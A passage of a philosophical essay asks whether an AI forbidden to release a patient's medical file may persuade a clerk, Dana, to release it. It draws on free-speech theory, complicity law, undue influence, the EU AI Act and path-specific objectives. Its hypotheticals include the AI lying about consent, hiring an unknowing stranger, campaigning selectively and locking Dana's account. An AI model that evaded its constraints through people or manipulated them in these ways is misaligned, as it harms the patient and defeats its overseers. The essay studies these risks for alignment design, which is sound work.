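In *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon defended a principle, which he named after John Stuart Mill, that rules out two reasons a state might give for restricting speech. According to the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression"*, the state may not appeal to the harm people suffer simply in coming to believe something false. It also may not appeal to the harm done by people's later acts if the speech contributed only by leading them to think those acts worth doing.

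Suppose a pamphlet persuades its readers to loot the British Museum on the grounds that the art belongs to everybody. Under the Millian Principle, the looting does not justify banning the pamphlet. If the pamphlet also describes the security plans and hidden passages, the principle no longer protects it, because it supplies means as well as reasons. Orders, threats and rewards are also unprotected, because they change a listener's reasons rather than merely pointing them out. The principle would therefore not protect the payment to the stranger in (E). But it apparently would protect the lie in (D), since the lie works by giving Dana a false belief that makes the release seem worth doing. In this respect the Millian Principle is more permissive than the voluntary intervention principle, under which the lie makes the release count as the AI's act.

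Scanlon argued that a person who acts on reasons heard from someone else has judged those reasons to be good enough, so the speaker's contribution is "superseded by the agent's own judgement". Moles Velazquez (2007), in *Autonomy, Freedom of Speech and Mental Contamination*, observes that the same reasoning could clear gun sellers of any responsibility for shootings. He also doubts that giving someone reasons to act is easy to separate from giving them the means. In an example from the MIT notes, someone tells a would-be robber that a certain bank has lax security, which is both a reason to choose that bank and a help in robbing it.

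Scanlon's other argument was about legitimate government. Autonomous people must decide for themselves what to believe and how to weigh reasons for acting. He thought they could not see themselves as autonomous and also give the state the power to shield them from bad arguments.

In *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?*, Scanlon (2011) withdraws his earlier appeal to autonomy, calling it a mistake because it is "implausibly broad". He had argued that listeners are responsible for their own beliefs, so no restriction on speech could rest on the harm of misleading them. But this would count against laws on false advertising, which may well serve the interests of the people who see the advertisements. He now asks whether a particular government power threatens people's interests in speaking and in hearing what others say. A government that could suppress political falsehoods would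 clearly threaten citizens' important interest in making up their own minds about politics, so he keeps his old conclusion for public discourse.

Even Scanlon's original principle would not show that an AI may persuade Dana. Scanlon wrote in 1972 that his argument rested on a limit to state authority, not on an individual right, and his 2011 essay still treats freedom of expression mainly as a limit on government. Someone may have a right against police interference when he urges his neighbours to break the law, but it doesn't follow that he ought to urge them. A company that trains its AI not to campaign for the release of medical files is not censoring Dana or anyone else.

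The Millian Principle would matter directly if a legislature ordered every AI company to adopt an attribution rule. Scanlon's later argument from interests matters even without such a law. If most people come to rely on a few AI systems for information, restrictive rules in those systems could limit what people can find out roughly as much as censorship would. This is a reason to protect the truthful answer to Dana's question in (A), but it gives less support to the AI's campaign in (B). Human speakers have an interest in winning others over to their values, and it is doubtful that the hospital's AI does.

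### Engaging with people and managing them

Attribution may also seem disrespectful, because an AI that enters Dana's decision in its own record appears to treat her as a device that turns messages into releases. The philosopher P. F. Strawson distinguished two attitudes towards people in his 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*. We normally engage with others as participants in a relationship, so we argue with them, feel grateful for their kindness and resent their insults. But we can also take what he called the objective attitude, and see a person as someone to manage, treat or train. We take it towards people we cannot reason with, such as those with severe delusions. Strawson noticed that we sometimes take it towards ordinary adults too, as a policy or for relief from the strain of involvement.

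If an AI estimates how likely Dana is to send the file if it says *m*, and chooses its words accordingly, it seems to be taking an extreme form of the objective attitude toward her. Dana would have reason to resent a colleague who wouldn't tell her what a study was for because he thought there was a 90% chance she would misbehave. She might well reply that he should tell her the truth and let her decide.

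But even if its designers treat the act as Dana's, the AI may still manage her instead of engaging with her. If its constraint ignores what she does, it is free to pick whichever message is most likely to get her to send the file. That manages her more intrusively than declining to press the case does.

Whether it is disrespectful to predict what someone will do depends on how the speaker uses the prediction. A friend who breaks bad news gently has thought about how the listener will take it, which isn't disrespectful. Under Strawson's distinction, Dana can fairly object to the foresight version of attribution, which can make the AI keep quiet because of what she might choose, but not to the aim version, which lets it answer her.

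### Whether charging the AI excuses Dana

People also fear that if the AI has to answer for the release, Dana will not have to. Blomberg replied that blame is not a fixed amount. Moles Velazquez calls the opposite view the bucket theory of responsibility and cites Robert Nozick's rejection of it in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). An example supports Nozick. Suppose two clerks, neither knowing about the other, email the same file to the same research team at the same moment. Each is as responsible for the disclosure as if the other had not sent it.

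This answers the worry that attribution excuses Dana, but it doesn't show that attribution is correct. Moles Velazquez notes that Scanlon did not hold the bucket theory either. Scanlon claimed that the listener's judgement breaks the speaker's connection to the act, and someone can believe that without thinking there is a fixed amount of blame to share.

Bazargan-Forward argues that the earlier actor's involvement can even make the later actor's conduct worse. He considers cases where one person makes a harm much more likely, and it would not have happened otherwise, but it comes about through someone else's voluntary act. In his main example, a construction worker carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal finds them, goes for a joyride and damages property. The worker is now accountable, in the sense that the owners may demand compensation from him if the vandal escapes.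 The vandal made him liable by using his mistake for an end he rejects, so she has wronged him as well as the owners. If he had forgotten the parking brake and a gale had pushed the bulldozer into a wall, he would also have had to pay, but nobody would have wronged him.

The argument has an odd result when the earlier actor is reckless. Bazargan-Forward imagines a man who throws his gun collection out of his car window in a high-crime part of town. Someone picks up one of the guns and uses it to commit a murder. Bazargan-Forward thinks the murderer also wrongs the man who threw the guns away, although that man would be a hypocrite to complain. Readers who reject that conclusion can still accept the more modest claim that the worker's liability does not reduce the vandal's.

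In (A), Dana may also use the AI's honest answer for a purpose that the AI's instructions rule out. It is doubtful that she could wrong the AI, but she could certainly wrong the hospital, which may have to compensate the patient. In (B) she doesn't wrong the AI on any view, because it wanted the file released and she frustrated no purpose it had. Bazargan-Forward's argument is of only limited help with persuasion. He assumes that neither person intends the harm, and he leaves aside whether it matters that the earlier person supplied a motive rather than a means. He also leaves open whether the later person's choice makes the earlier person's conduct less bad, as defenders of the voluntary intervention principle believe.

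### A reason to stop Dana

Attribution also has a more practical drawback, which is that it can require the AI to obstruct the person it has persuaded. Suppose the AI has truthfully told Dana that the file would help the team, and she is now attaching it to an email, with a 0.9 chance that she will send it. If sending it would count as the AI's own act and score −1, doing nothing has an expected score of −0.9. Locking her account lowers the chance to 0.1, for an expected score of −0.1. In Barrington's scheme ordinary value only breaks ties, so the AI has to prefer the lock, however much it disrupts her work, unless the lock breaks some other duty.

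Attributing persuaded acts to the AI undermines one attraction of an agent-relative constraint, which is that an AI forbidden to release files has no duty to police the clerks. The AI would then have that duty towards anyone whose release would count as its own because of something it said. If the hospital's AI talks to the whole staff every day, that could mean nearly everyone.

It is good for an AI to have some reasons of this kind. Bazargan-Forward imagines that the construction worker realises his mistake and watches on a video feed as the vandal walks up to the bulldozer. We would expect him to call the police. Likewise, an AI that has wrongly talked Dana into sending a file ought to tell her so before she sends it. The danger comes from giving that reason absolute priority and not limiting how the AI may act on it.

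Designers could avoid most of the danger by attaching the penalty to the message instead of Dana's later act. The AI would work out the penalty from what it intended or expected when it sent the message. Nothing Dana did afterwards could change the penalty, so the AI would gain nothing by locking her out. A separate, more modest duty could require the AI to correct itself by warning Dana, but not by restraining her. The aim version needs this protection less than the foresight version does, because an AI that obeys the aim version will not have sent the sort of message that makes her release count.

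The objection that attribution treats people as unfree is therefore strong against rules that lead the AI to withhold truthful answers or restrain people because of what they might choose, but weak against a rule that only forbids the AI from trying to get people to do wrong.

### Solicitation, complicity and a duty not to instigate

Courts that attribute a crime to the person who committed it still punish others for their part in it. Solicitation is the crime of asking or urging someone to commit an offence. Moore classes it with attempt and conspiracy as an inchoate crime, which means the offender must have had in view the harm the law is meant to prevent but need not have caused it. A man who urges a friend to burn down a warehouse can be guilty of solicitation even if the friend refuses.

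Complicity makes a person guilty of someone else's crime because he intentionally helped or encouraged it. Complicity is closer to attribution, but a conviction still depends on what the accomplice himself did and intended. In *People v. Beeman*, which Kadish discusses, a man described the layout and contents of his sister-in-law's house to two burglars, and there was evidence that he knew what they were planning. The trial judge told the jury that this knowledge was enough to convict him. The Supreme Court of California reversed the conviction because the prosecution also had to prove that he meant to commit, encourage or facilitate the burglary. English law has generally required only knowledge.

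Some American states compromise by punishing knowing help as a separate crime of facilitation, with a fraction of the sentence for the main offence. New York's version covers someone who provides the means or opportunity for a crime while believing that the other person probably intends to commit one. It does not cover mere encouragement, apparently because lawmakers worried more about deterring lawful speech than other lawful conduct.

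Courts have not always been so careful. In many American states, an accomplice to one crime is also liable for any others that were reasonably foreseeable. In one California case, Luparello told his associates to get information from a man "at any cost". They failed, and one of them later shot that man dead. The court upheld Luparello's conviction for first-degree murder. Kadish objects that this punishes a person for a premeditated killing he did not premeditate. A designer who copied that doctrine would bring back the open-ended responsibility of the foresight version.

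Solicitation is a better model. Designers could treat the release as Dana's act and give the AI a *duty not to instigate*. The AI may not send a message or make an offer to get a person to do something that its own constraint forbids and that the person is not entitled to do. The AI breaks this duty when it sends the message, whether or not the person acts on it. The AI may still suggest deleting duplicates to the records manager, because she is entitled to delete them.

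The duty not to instigate would also stop the AI from spreading a forbidden effort over many weak attempts. Suppose it writes to thirty clerks, and each message has a 3% chance of getting the file released. If the AI scores each message by the risk it adds, each scores −0.03, which rounds to zero on a scale of tenths. But if the clerks decide independently, there is about a 60% chance that at least one sends the file. Barrington's finer rounding would catch this only after the AI had taken some of the risk, whereas the first message would already breach the duty.

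Designers could penalize the breach less than a release, as the facilitation statutes do. Even a small penalty would keep the AI from instigating, as long as it did not round to zero, because the AI can always say nothing, which normally scores zero. Designers could also make the required mental state depend on the stakes. Kadish reports that the minority of American jurisdictions that accept knowledge in place of purpose do so mainly for serious crimes. An AI might therefore have a duty not to set out to get medical files released, and a stricter duty never to give help that it knows will go toward a mass-casualty weapon.

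The table compares the bare rule with the rule plus a duty not to instigate, on the assumption that in (B) and (C) Dana already wanted to help researchers.

| Variant | The act stays with the person who chose it | The same rule with a duty not to instigate |
|---|---|---|
| (A) Truthful answer to Dana's question | Permitted | Permitted, since the AI is not trying to get the file released |
| (B) True facts, volunteered to get the release | Permitted | Forbidden |
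| (C) Only the facts that favour release | Permitted, since Dana knows that consent is missing | Forbidden |
| (D) Lie about the consent form | Forbidden, since Dana's act is not informed | Forbidden on both grounds |
| (E) Payment to an unknowing stranger | Forbidden, since the stranger's act is not informed | Forbidden on both grounds |

Adding the duty gives the same verdicts as the aim version of attribution, and it has the same weakness, since an AI can still hide its aim behind a habit of answering enthusiastically. The two rules differ when persuasion fails. If Dana reads the AI's message in (B) and deletes it, there is no release to attribute to the AI, but the AI has still broken its duty not to instigate. Engineers checking for a breach can look at the message and the AI's reasons for sending it, without having to establish what Dana would have done if she had never read it.

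## The case for judging how the AI influences people, not what they then do

The duty not to instigate still depends on what the AI wanted Dana to do. Some designers would instead regulate only how the AI influences her. Their rule forbids the AI to lie to Dana or play on her fears, whether it wants her to release a patient's file or order more printer paper. If it gives her honest reasons and she acts on them, it has followed the rule.

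Engineers can check whether a message is true without asking why the AI sent it. But lying is only the simplest kind of manipulation, and researchers disagree on how to define the other kinds.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) reviewed definitions of manipulation and found that they draw on four ideas: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. The paper mainly concerns manipulation that a system's designers did not want, which the system can pick up by imitating human writing or by learning what earns clicks and approval.

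An AI has an *incentive* to influence people if that would raise its reward in training. A video service that earns reward for watch time can gain by drawing viewers into a long series, because people dislike abandoning what they have started. Incentive is probably the easiest of the four to examine before release, since designers know what they reward. They still have to examine the whole training process, because a model can copy manipulative habits from its training text without being rewarded for them. A system may also have an incentive and not act on it.

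Carroll and colleagues say that a system has *intent* if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They describe a test by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, under which an agent intends an act if it performed the act, could have done something else, and expected no alternative to serve its goals better. To apply this test to Dana's AI, engineers would need to know its goals and its beliefs about the world, and they can't simply read either from a language model. They could instead change what the AI's actions can achieve and see whether its behaviour adapts. If they blocked Dana's account from sending files and the AI soon stopped telling her about the study, that would be good evidence that its messages were meant to get her to send the files.

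*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the AI is trying to change them. Engineers could ask Dana whether she noticed anything, but she may be wrong about how the system works, and the question may prompt her to say yes. They could instead measure how well people understand the system in general, but that is a poor substitute when the designers don't fully understand it either.

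Whether influence harms people depends on what would have happened otherwise. Comparing people with their earlier selves doesn't establish harm, because people change anyway, often for the better, as when a news service keeps its readers informed. Some influence that bypasses reasoning may also do good. When a country registers everyone as an organ donor unless they opt out, many more people are registered, largely because changing a default takes effort. Whether this manipulates them is disputed.

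A definition need not use all four. Some philosophers require intent, but Marcia Baron thinks it is enough for manipulators to pursue an aim and be reckless about how they achieve it. The working definition here, influence that deceives people or bypasses their reasoning, is closest to covertness. Like most of the definitions Carroll and colleagues discuss, it is about what happens to the person the AI influences. In the hospital case that person is Dana, but the constraint exists to protect the patient.

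### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The current version, introduced on 29 October 2026 in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is organised around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The model should approach questions objectively unless a user or developer explicitly asks it to take a side, and it may not infer that request from what it thinks they would like to hear. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version, described a similar idea as "avoiding steering users with an agenda".

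Some of OpenAI's commitments bind the company more than the model. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) promised not to allow its models to be used to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and reports that these "red lines" have not changed. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, this is a promise about incentives, and it applies before the model writes anything.

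OpenAI treats some kinds of influence more strictly than others. Objectivity is only a default, so a research department could tell the model to argue for sharing data. But OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that in October 2025 the company added a rule, which neither users nor developers can override, against language that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the model.

These are mostly rules about means, but OpenAI does not rely on them alone. Newsroom America reports that minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Mowshowitz found a new note that bars the model from getting round prohibitions "through delegation or indirect action". If the model may not release a file, persuading Dana to release it could well count as indirect action, even if everything it tells her is true. The note applies most clearly when the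 model hands a forbidden task to someone who will carry it out, as in (E), and less clearly when someone hears the facts and makes up her own mind.

The same version warns against the opposite mistake. A model that privately decides what people really want "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment", so it should instead help them consider things they may have overlooked. An AI could cite this as a reason to tell Dana about the study's benefits, but it is an equally good reason to mention the missing consent. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

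### Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act

European law takes a narrower approach. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited companies and others from selling, deploying or using an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
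3. They cause someone to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The article's first condition concerns the AI's methods, and the others concern their effects. When the AI tells Dana in (D) that the patient has signed a consent form, it uses a deceptive technique and deprives her of the fact she most needs. If she would otherwise have refused, the lie also meets the third condition. The fourth, significant harm, is less certain. Sending a psychiatric record to a patient's employer would probably cause such harm, but sending a routine record to a careful research team might not. A design rule against manipulation would forbid the lie in both cases, even if Dana checked the records and found no form.

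Lawmakers had good reason to include harm, since the Act's heaviest fines apply to this article and a ban on every misleading message would cover a lot of petty salesmanship. Designers who train an AI not to lie don't have that problem. The third condition also requires deciding what Dana would have done without the message, a question that a rule about methods was supposed to avoid. In one respect, though, the article suits constraints better than most definitions of manipulation do, because it counts harm to "another person", which includes the patient.

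The lawmakers chose the words "the aim or the effect" in the list to avoid having to prove a system's intent. The article's effect-based test covers a system that learned to distort people's decisions by accident, provided it uses prohibited techniques. It would still not normally cover an honest campaign such as (B), because true and openly stated facts improve Dana's ability to make an informed decision.

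### Removing the reward for changing someone's choice

A ban on manipulation doesn't change the AI's goals. If the AI still gains whenever Dana sends a file, it has a reason to look for the most effective message that the ban permits. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose changing the goals instead. They call part of the world *delicate* if a good reward for it is hard to specify and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one example, and Dana's choice could be another.

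Their method uses a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Let *A* be the AI's output, *Z* Dana's choice, *S* everything else the output affects, and *R* the AI's reward. One path runs from *A* through *S* to *R*, as when a clear summary saves the research team time. Another runs from *A* through *Z* to *R*, as when a message gets Dana to send the file and the file helps the team. An AI can have an incentive to control Dana's choice only if the diagram has a path of the second kind.

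Designers cannot always remove the path by leaving Dana out of the reward. If they reward the AI only for the success of the team's project, the AI still gains by influencing her, because her choice affects the project.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore cut the path on the other side of *Z*, in the calculation that the AI learns from. They score each output *a* as though Dana had done whatever she would have done after a default output *ā*, such as silence. If *U* is total reward, the two objectives are

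ordinary: E[*U*(*a*, *Z*ₐ)]  path-specific: E[*U*(*a*, *Z*_ā)]

where *Z*ₐ is Dana's choice after the AI's actual output and *Z*_ā is her choice after the default. To use invented numbers, suppose that releasing the file is worth 10 to the team, and that each message also has some value of its own.

| Message | Other value | Chance that Dana sends the file | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
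|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence (the default) | 0 | 30% | 3 | 3 |
| Plain summary of the study | 2 | 34% | 5.4 | 5 |
| Campaign for release | 1 | 90% | 10 | 4 |

The campaign scores highest by a wide margin under the ordinary objective. The path-specific objective uses 30% in every row, so the AI gets no credit for changing Dana's mind, and the plain summary scores highest.

The plain summary still makes Dana slightly more likely to send the file. A rule against affecting her at all would penalise the summary, and might lead the AI to withhold it or to stop her from acting on it. The path-specific objective avoids this problem because it ignores any change in her choice, so the AI gains nothing by locking her account, just as it gains nothing by campaigning. This is a considerable advantage over the foresight version of attribution, which can give an AI reason to obstruct the people it has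 talked to.

But an AI with no incentive to influence people may still influence them a great deal by accident. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is also *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a thing to a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure but survives any amount of fumbling. If Dana's colleagues tend to send files whenever anyone mentions a study, they are not very stable, and even a dull newsletter could lead them to release some.

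The calculation is also hard to carry out because it requires Dana to respond to a different message while the rest of the world responds to the AI's actual one, and nobody can run that experiment. Except for effects a single step ahead, designers generally cannot get the numbers from experiments alone. They need a causal model of how Dana and the hospital behave, and any errors in that model carry over to the AI.

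### When useful advice works through the same path

Suppose the hospital also uses the AI to remind patients to take their blood pressure tablets. A reminder does good only if the patient takes the tablets. If designers exclude effects that depend on the patient's choice from the AI's objective, a clear reminder scores no better than a blank message. The same applies when the AI warns Dana that a patient has not consented. The warning is useful because it might change what she does, but a path-specific objective gives no credit for that effect.

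Designers could reward the AI for making a message accurate and clear, or for how well the reader understands it, while ignoring what the reader then does. Dana's AI would try to make sure she understood the position on consent and would have no stake in her decision, roughly as people expect of a good reference librarian. However, this requires a diagram that separates what Dana understands from what she wants and chooses. Carroll and colleagues warn that an AI's internal picture of a person may not separate these.

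Later work has made the idea easier to apply without removing this difficulty. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar and other colleagues train an agent to look only one step ahead, and reward each step according to how good an overseer judges it to be. Dana's AI would then be rewarded if the overseer approved of its message, and would get nothing more if she sent the file. But the overseer must be able to recognise a campaign, and the AI may never learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll and other colleagues compared eight ways of defining what an AI should aim for when it can change people's preferences. Each either allowed influence that people might not want or made the AI too cautious.

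Path-specific objectives also fit the ban on manipulation less well than they first appear to. They remove the AI's reason for wanting Dana to send the file, so they discourage a truthful campaign as much as a lie. Farquhar and colleagues describe the result as an agent that does not intend to influence the delicate state, which makes their method closer to the aim version of attribution, where the AI answers for acts it set out to bring about. The method also doesn't replace a rule against lying, because an AI that learned to lie by copying human liars may keep doing it even when it has nothing to gain.

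### Five ways of getting the file

The table applies the ban on manipulation, the EU article and the path-specific objective to Dana's case.

| Variant | Ban on manipulation | Article 5(1)(a) | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Truthful answer to Dana's question | Permitted | Not covered | No reason to withhold it |
| (B) True facts, volunteered to get the release | Permitted | Normally not covered | No reward for the release |
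| (C) Only the facts that favour release | Forbidden if the omission misleads her | Covered if it is deceptive, changes her decision and makes significant harm likely | No reward for the release |
| (D) Lie about the consent form | Forbidden | Covered if it changes her decision and makes significant harm likely | No reward for the release |
| (E) Payment to an unknowing stranger | Forbidden if silence about the file counts as deception | Same conditions as (C) | No reward, if the stranger's choice also counts as delicate |

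Whether the ban rules out (C) depends on how much it requires a speaker to disclose. El-Sayed and Brown (2024) quote a definition of AI deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth. An AI can do this without saying anything false. Deceptive Design's *Drawing a line between persuasion and manipulation* uses the term "indirect deception" for a product misleading its users by leaving out relevant information, and acknowledges that the 

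category is hard to define. If the AI describes everything the file could contribute and never mentions that the team can manage without it, Dana will probably conclude that the team needs the file. Because that conclusion is false and bears directly on her decision, there is a good case for calling (C) manipulation. But every answer leaves something out, and engineers may have to ask what the AI was trying to achieve to tell a selective answer from a short one. That would make the ban harder to check and so reduce one of its advantages.

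Paying the stranger in (E) is not obviously manipulation either. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* distinguishes trading from deception, coercion and nudging as ways software can steer people, and paying someone to run an errand is a trade. It might be deceptive because the AI doesn't tell the stranger what he is carrying. But if the AI told him and he took the job anyway, a rule against manipulation would not forbid it. An AI that is forbidden to release medical records could therefore hire people to release them, as long as it was honest about the work.

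(B) is the most important test, because the AI says only true things and aims at exactly the result its constraint forbids. Defenders of the ban can reply that Dana has lost nothing. She knows there is no consent, she has better information than before, and she is free to refuse. If she sends the file, the hospital can discipline her, and it can require a second signature if it worries that other clerks will do the same. Defenders can add that a rule against true statements made for the wrong reason would force engineers to judge the AI's motives, which are much harder to establish than whether it told the truth.

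This is a good defence of how the AI treated Dana, but the patient has still lost the protection that the constraint was meant to provide. The same defence would apply to Stringer in Blomberg's Testimony example, who gets Omar to kill Mouzone by telling Omar the truth. Designers also can't count on a second signature when the forbidden act is a killing. An AI under an absolute constraint against murder could never break the ban on manipulation and still seek out people with real grievances and tell them where to find their enemies.

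Defenders could strengthen the ban by requiring the AI to disclose its aim. Carroll and colleagues define influence as covert when a person is unaware of how an AI is trying to change them, so an AI could covertly influence Dana with only true facts if she mistook its campaign for a routine briefing. Under a disclosure rule, the AI would have to tell her that it was writing because it wanted the file sent. Many clerks would become suspicious, and some would report it, which would be useful. But a clerk who already sympathised with the researchers might welcome the encouragement, and the AI could honestly persuade her to do what it may not do itself.

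Another possible fix is to treat even honest argument as manipulation when the speaker is so much more skilled than the listener that the listener's own judgement hardly matters. The law of undue influence similarly considers the relationship between two people as well as what one said to the other. On this approach, the verdict on (B) would depend on how persuasive the AI is.

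## The case for attribution only where the AI is the much stronger persuader

Under both the voluntary intervention principle and the ban on manipulation, an honest campaign is treated the same way however persuasive the AI is. An intermediate rule would make attribution depend on how evenly matched the AI and the person were. Under this rule, Dana is responsible for what an equal persuades her to do, but if the AI could have persuaded almost any clerk to send the file, the release counts as the AI's own act. The law of undue influence is one model for such a rule, and several writers on AI have borrowed another from the law that governs trustees, doctors and lawyers.

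### The presumption of undue influence

English courts can set aside a gift or a contract if one person obtained it by abusing their influence over another. The House of Lords restated this doctrine of undue influence in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001). The eight appeals it decided each involved a wife who had put up her share of the family home as security for her husband's debts or his company's. Hill's *Undue Influence* (2025) still lists the decision among the most prominent on the subject.

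Lord Nicholls, whose opinion had the support of all five judges, distinguished two kinds of undue influence. One is open pressure, such as an unlawful threat. The other grows out of a relationship in which one person has gained influence over the other and takes unfair advantage of it. Here the court need not find any particular act of persuasion. It will normally infer abuse from two facts, unless the stronger party offers a satisfactory explanation:

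1. The weaker party placed trust and confidence in the stronger, or the stronger had gained ascendancy over the weaker.
2. The transaction calls for an explanation, because the ordinary motives of people in that relationship do not readily account for it.

Once the weaker party has proved both, the stronger party must produce evidence to counter the inference. In an 1881 case, a father short of money got his inexperienced children to pledge their future inheritance to pay his mortgage debts. He never came to court to explain himself, and the children won.

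The second fact limits the doctrine. Without it, as Lord Nicholls pointed out, the law would have to treat every child's Christmas present to a parent as suspect. The worse the transaction is for the weaker party, the more convincing the explanation must be. The first fact sometimes needs no proof. The law presumes that a parent has influence over a child, a solicitor over a client, and a doctor over a patient, and it allows no evidence to the contrary, but it doesn't presume that they abused that influence.

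Independent advice can help rebut the inference, because an outside adviser will usually make the weaker party understand what she is about to do. But it is not conclusive, because someone may understand that she is giving away her house and still be acting under another person's influence. The court therefore has to ask whether the advice freed her from that influence.

The doctrine applies fairly easily to the hospital case. Dana trusts the AI to tell her what the research needs, and a clerk sending a medical file without consent calls for an explanation. The AI's designers would then have to show that she made up her own mind. They wouldn't have to show this if the AI had persuaded her to order more printer paper, because an ordinary act like that needs no explanation.

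Dana's case differs from the mortgage case in two ways. A court can cancel a mortgage after it is signed, but a file can't be taken back once it is sent, so a design rule has to work before the AI sends its message. The doctrine also protects the person under the influence, such as the wife, who stood to lose her own home. In Dana's case, the patient has the most to lose but had no part in the conversation.

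### Fiduciary duties for AI

A fiduciary is someone who must put another person's interests first because that person depends on their judgement. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) argues that chatbots designed to act like advisers should meet the same standard. A patient can't tell whether an operation is necessary, so the law forbids the surgeon to exploit that ignorance. A fiduciary chatbot would have to disclose its conflicts of interest, and might refuse to advise if a conflict was serious enough. Erickson accepts that such a chatbot could become overbearing, but says it should act as an adviser, not a moral authority. For example, it could warn a user about vaping and still answer questions about it.

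Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, places fiduciary duties on the developer instead of the AI. The duties arise when the developer commits, through its design of an assistant, to act in the user's interest, and the user reasonably relies on this. Lange treats fiduciary status as all or nothing, so a developer above the threshold owes all four classic duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour. These duties require more as the user's reliance grows, so the maker of a companion app has to be more careful and more candid than the maker of a productivity tool.

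The duty of loyalty helps explain what may be wrong with (B), the AI's honest campaign for release. Lange gives the example of a trustee who invests trust money in a venture from which she personally profits. She breaches her duty even if the venture succeeds, because the wrong lies in deciding under a conflict of interest. If the hospital's AI is supposed to advise Dana and instead campaigns for something that could lead to her losing her job, it has arguably been disloyal to her, even if everything it says is true and she deletes the message.

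Loyalty gives this result only if the AI owes it to Dana, since loyalty to the research team would be a reason to campaign. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue that it is often unclear whom an AI agent serves, because its trainer, its host, the application's developer and the user all shape what it does. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) raises the related problem of a company giving its agent secret instructions that conflict with the user's.

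The patient is nobody's client in any of these arrangements. Recent bills have the same limitation. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) describes a proposal that could make chatbot providers liable even if they had taken all reasonable care, but it would only create a duty to prevent injury "to a user". *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that AI agents owe loyalty to the person they work for and also owe the public reasonable care, which means avoiding acts that could foreseeably cause legal harm. That second duty could cover the patient, but it would apply however persuasive the AI was.

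### Threshold, sliding and presumption rules

A designer could turn these legal ideas into an attribution rule in at least three ways. Each starts from the foresight version's penalty for a message *m* and multiplies it by a weight *w*:

*D(m)* = −*w* · [*P*(X | *m*) − *P*(X | no message)]

Let *a* be the AI's persuasive advantage, in percentage points. It is the chance that someone in Dana's position does X after hearing from the AI, minus the chance that they do X after hearing from a skilled human with the same aim.

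- *Threshold rule:* *w* is 1 if *a* is above a cut-off *t*, and 0 otherwise.
- *Sliding rule:* *w* is *a* divided by a scale *s*. It cannot go below 0 or above 1.
- *Presumption rule:* *w* is 1 unless the person had disclosure of the AI's aim, time to reflect and independent advice, in which case it is 0.

The presumption rule does not require measuring *a*. It presumes that the AI is the stronger party, as English law does with doctors and solicitors, and the test is whether anything has made up for the imbalance. It also needs no separate check that the act calls for an explanation, because it applies only to acts that the AI's own constraint forbids.

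| Rule | Input | Who supplies it | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The advantage *a* and the cut-off *t* | Outside testers measure *a*, and the designers choose *t* | All of the penalty or none |
| Sliding | The advantage *a* and the scale *s* | Outside testers measure *a*, and the designers choose *s* | A fraction of the penalty |
| Presumption | Evidence of disclosure, delay and advice | The hospital's message logs and the independent adviser | All of the penalty, unless all three safeguards are present |

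The figures in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Dana sends the file if nobody writes to her, and a 60% chance if a skilled human colleague campaigns for it. A highly persuasive AI raises the chance to 90%, so its advantage over the colleague is 30 points. A weaker AI raises it to 66%, for an advantage of 6 points. The designers set the cut-off *t* at 20 points and the scale *s* at 50, and the AI rounds each score to the nearest 0.1.

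| Rule applied to (B) | Highly persuasive AI | Weaker AI |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | −0.6: forbidden | 0: permitted |
| Sliding | −0.36, which rounds to −0.4: forbidden | −0.04, which rounds to 0: permitted |
| Presumption, where Dana has had no independent advice | −0.6: forbidden | −0.36, which rounds to −0.4: forbidden |
| Presumption, where Dana has had all three safeguards | 0: permitted | 0: permitted |

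The threshold rule lets the weaker AI campaign for the release of a patient's confidential file because a skilled human would have been nearly as persuasive. But the campaign still more than doubles the chance that Dana sends the file, and the AI's small advantage over a human does not reduce the harm to the patient.

The legal test for undue influence is how the two people in the relationship compare with each other, not how the stronger one compares with a professional persuader. If designers followed the law and measured the AI against Dana herself, most capable systems would exceed almost any cut-off with most people, and the threshold rule would attribute to the AI nearly every act it persuaded people to do.

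### Fractions of an absolute constraint

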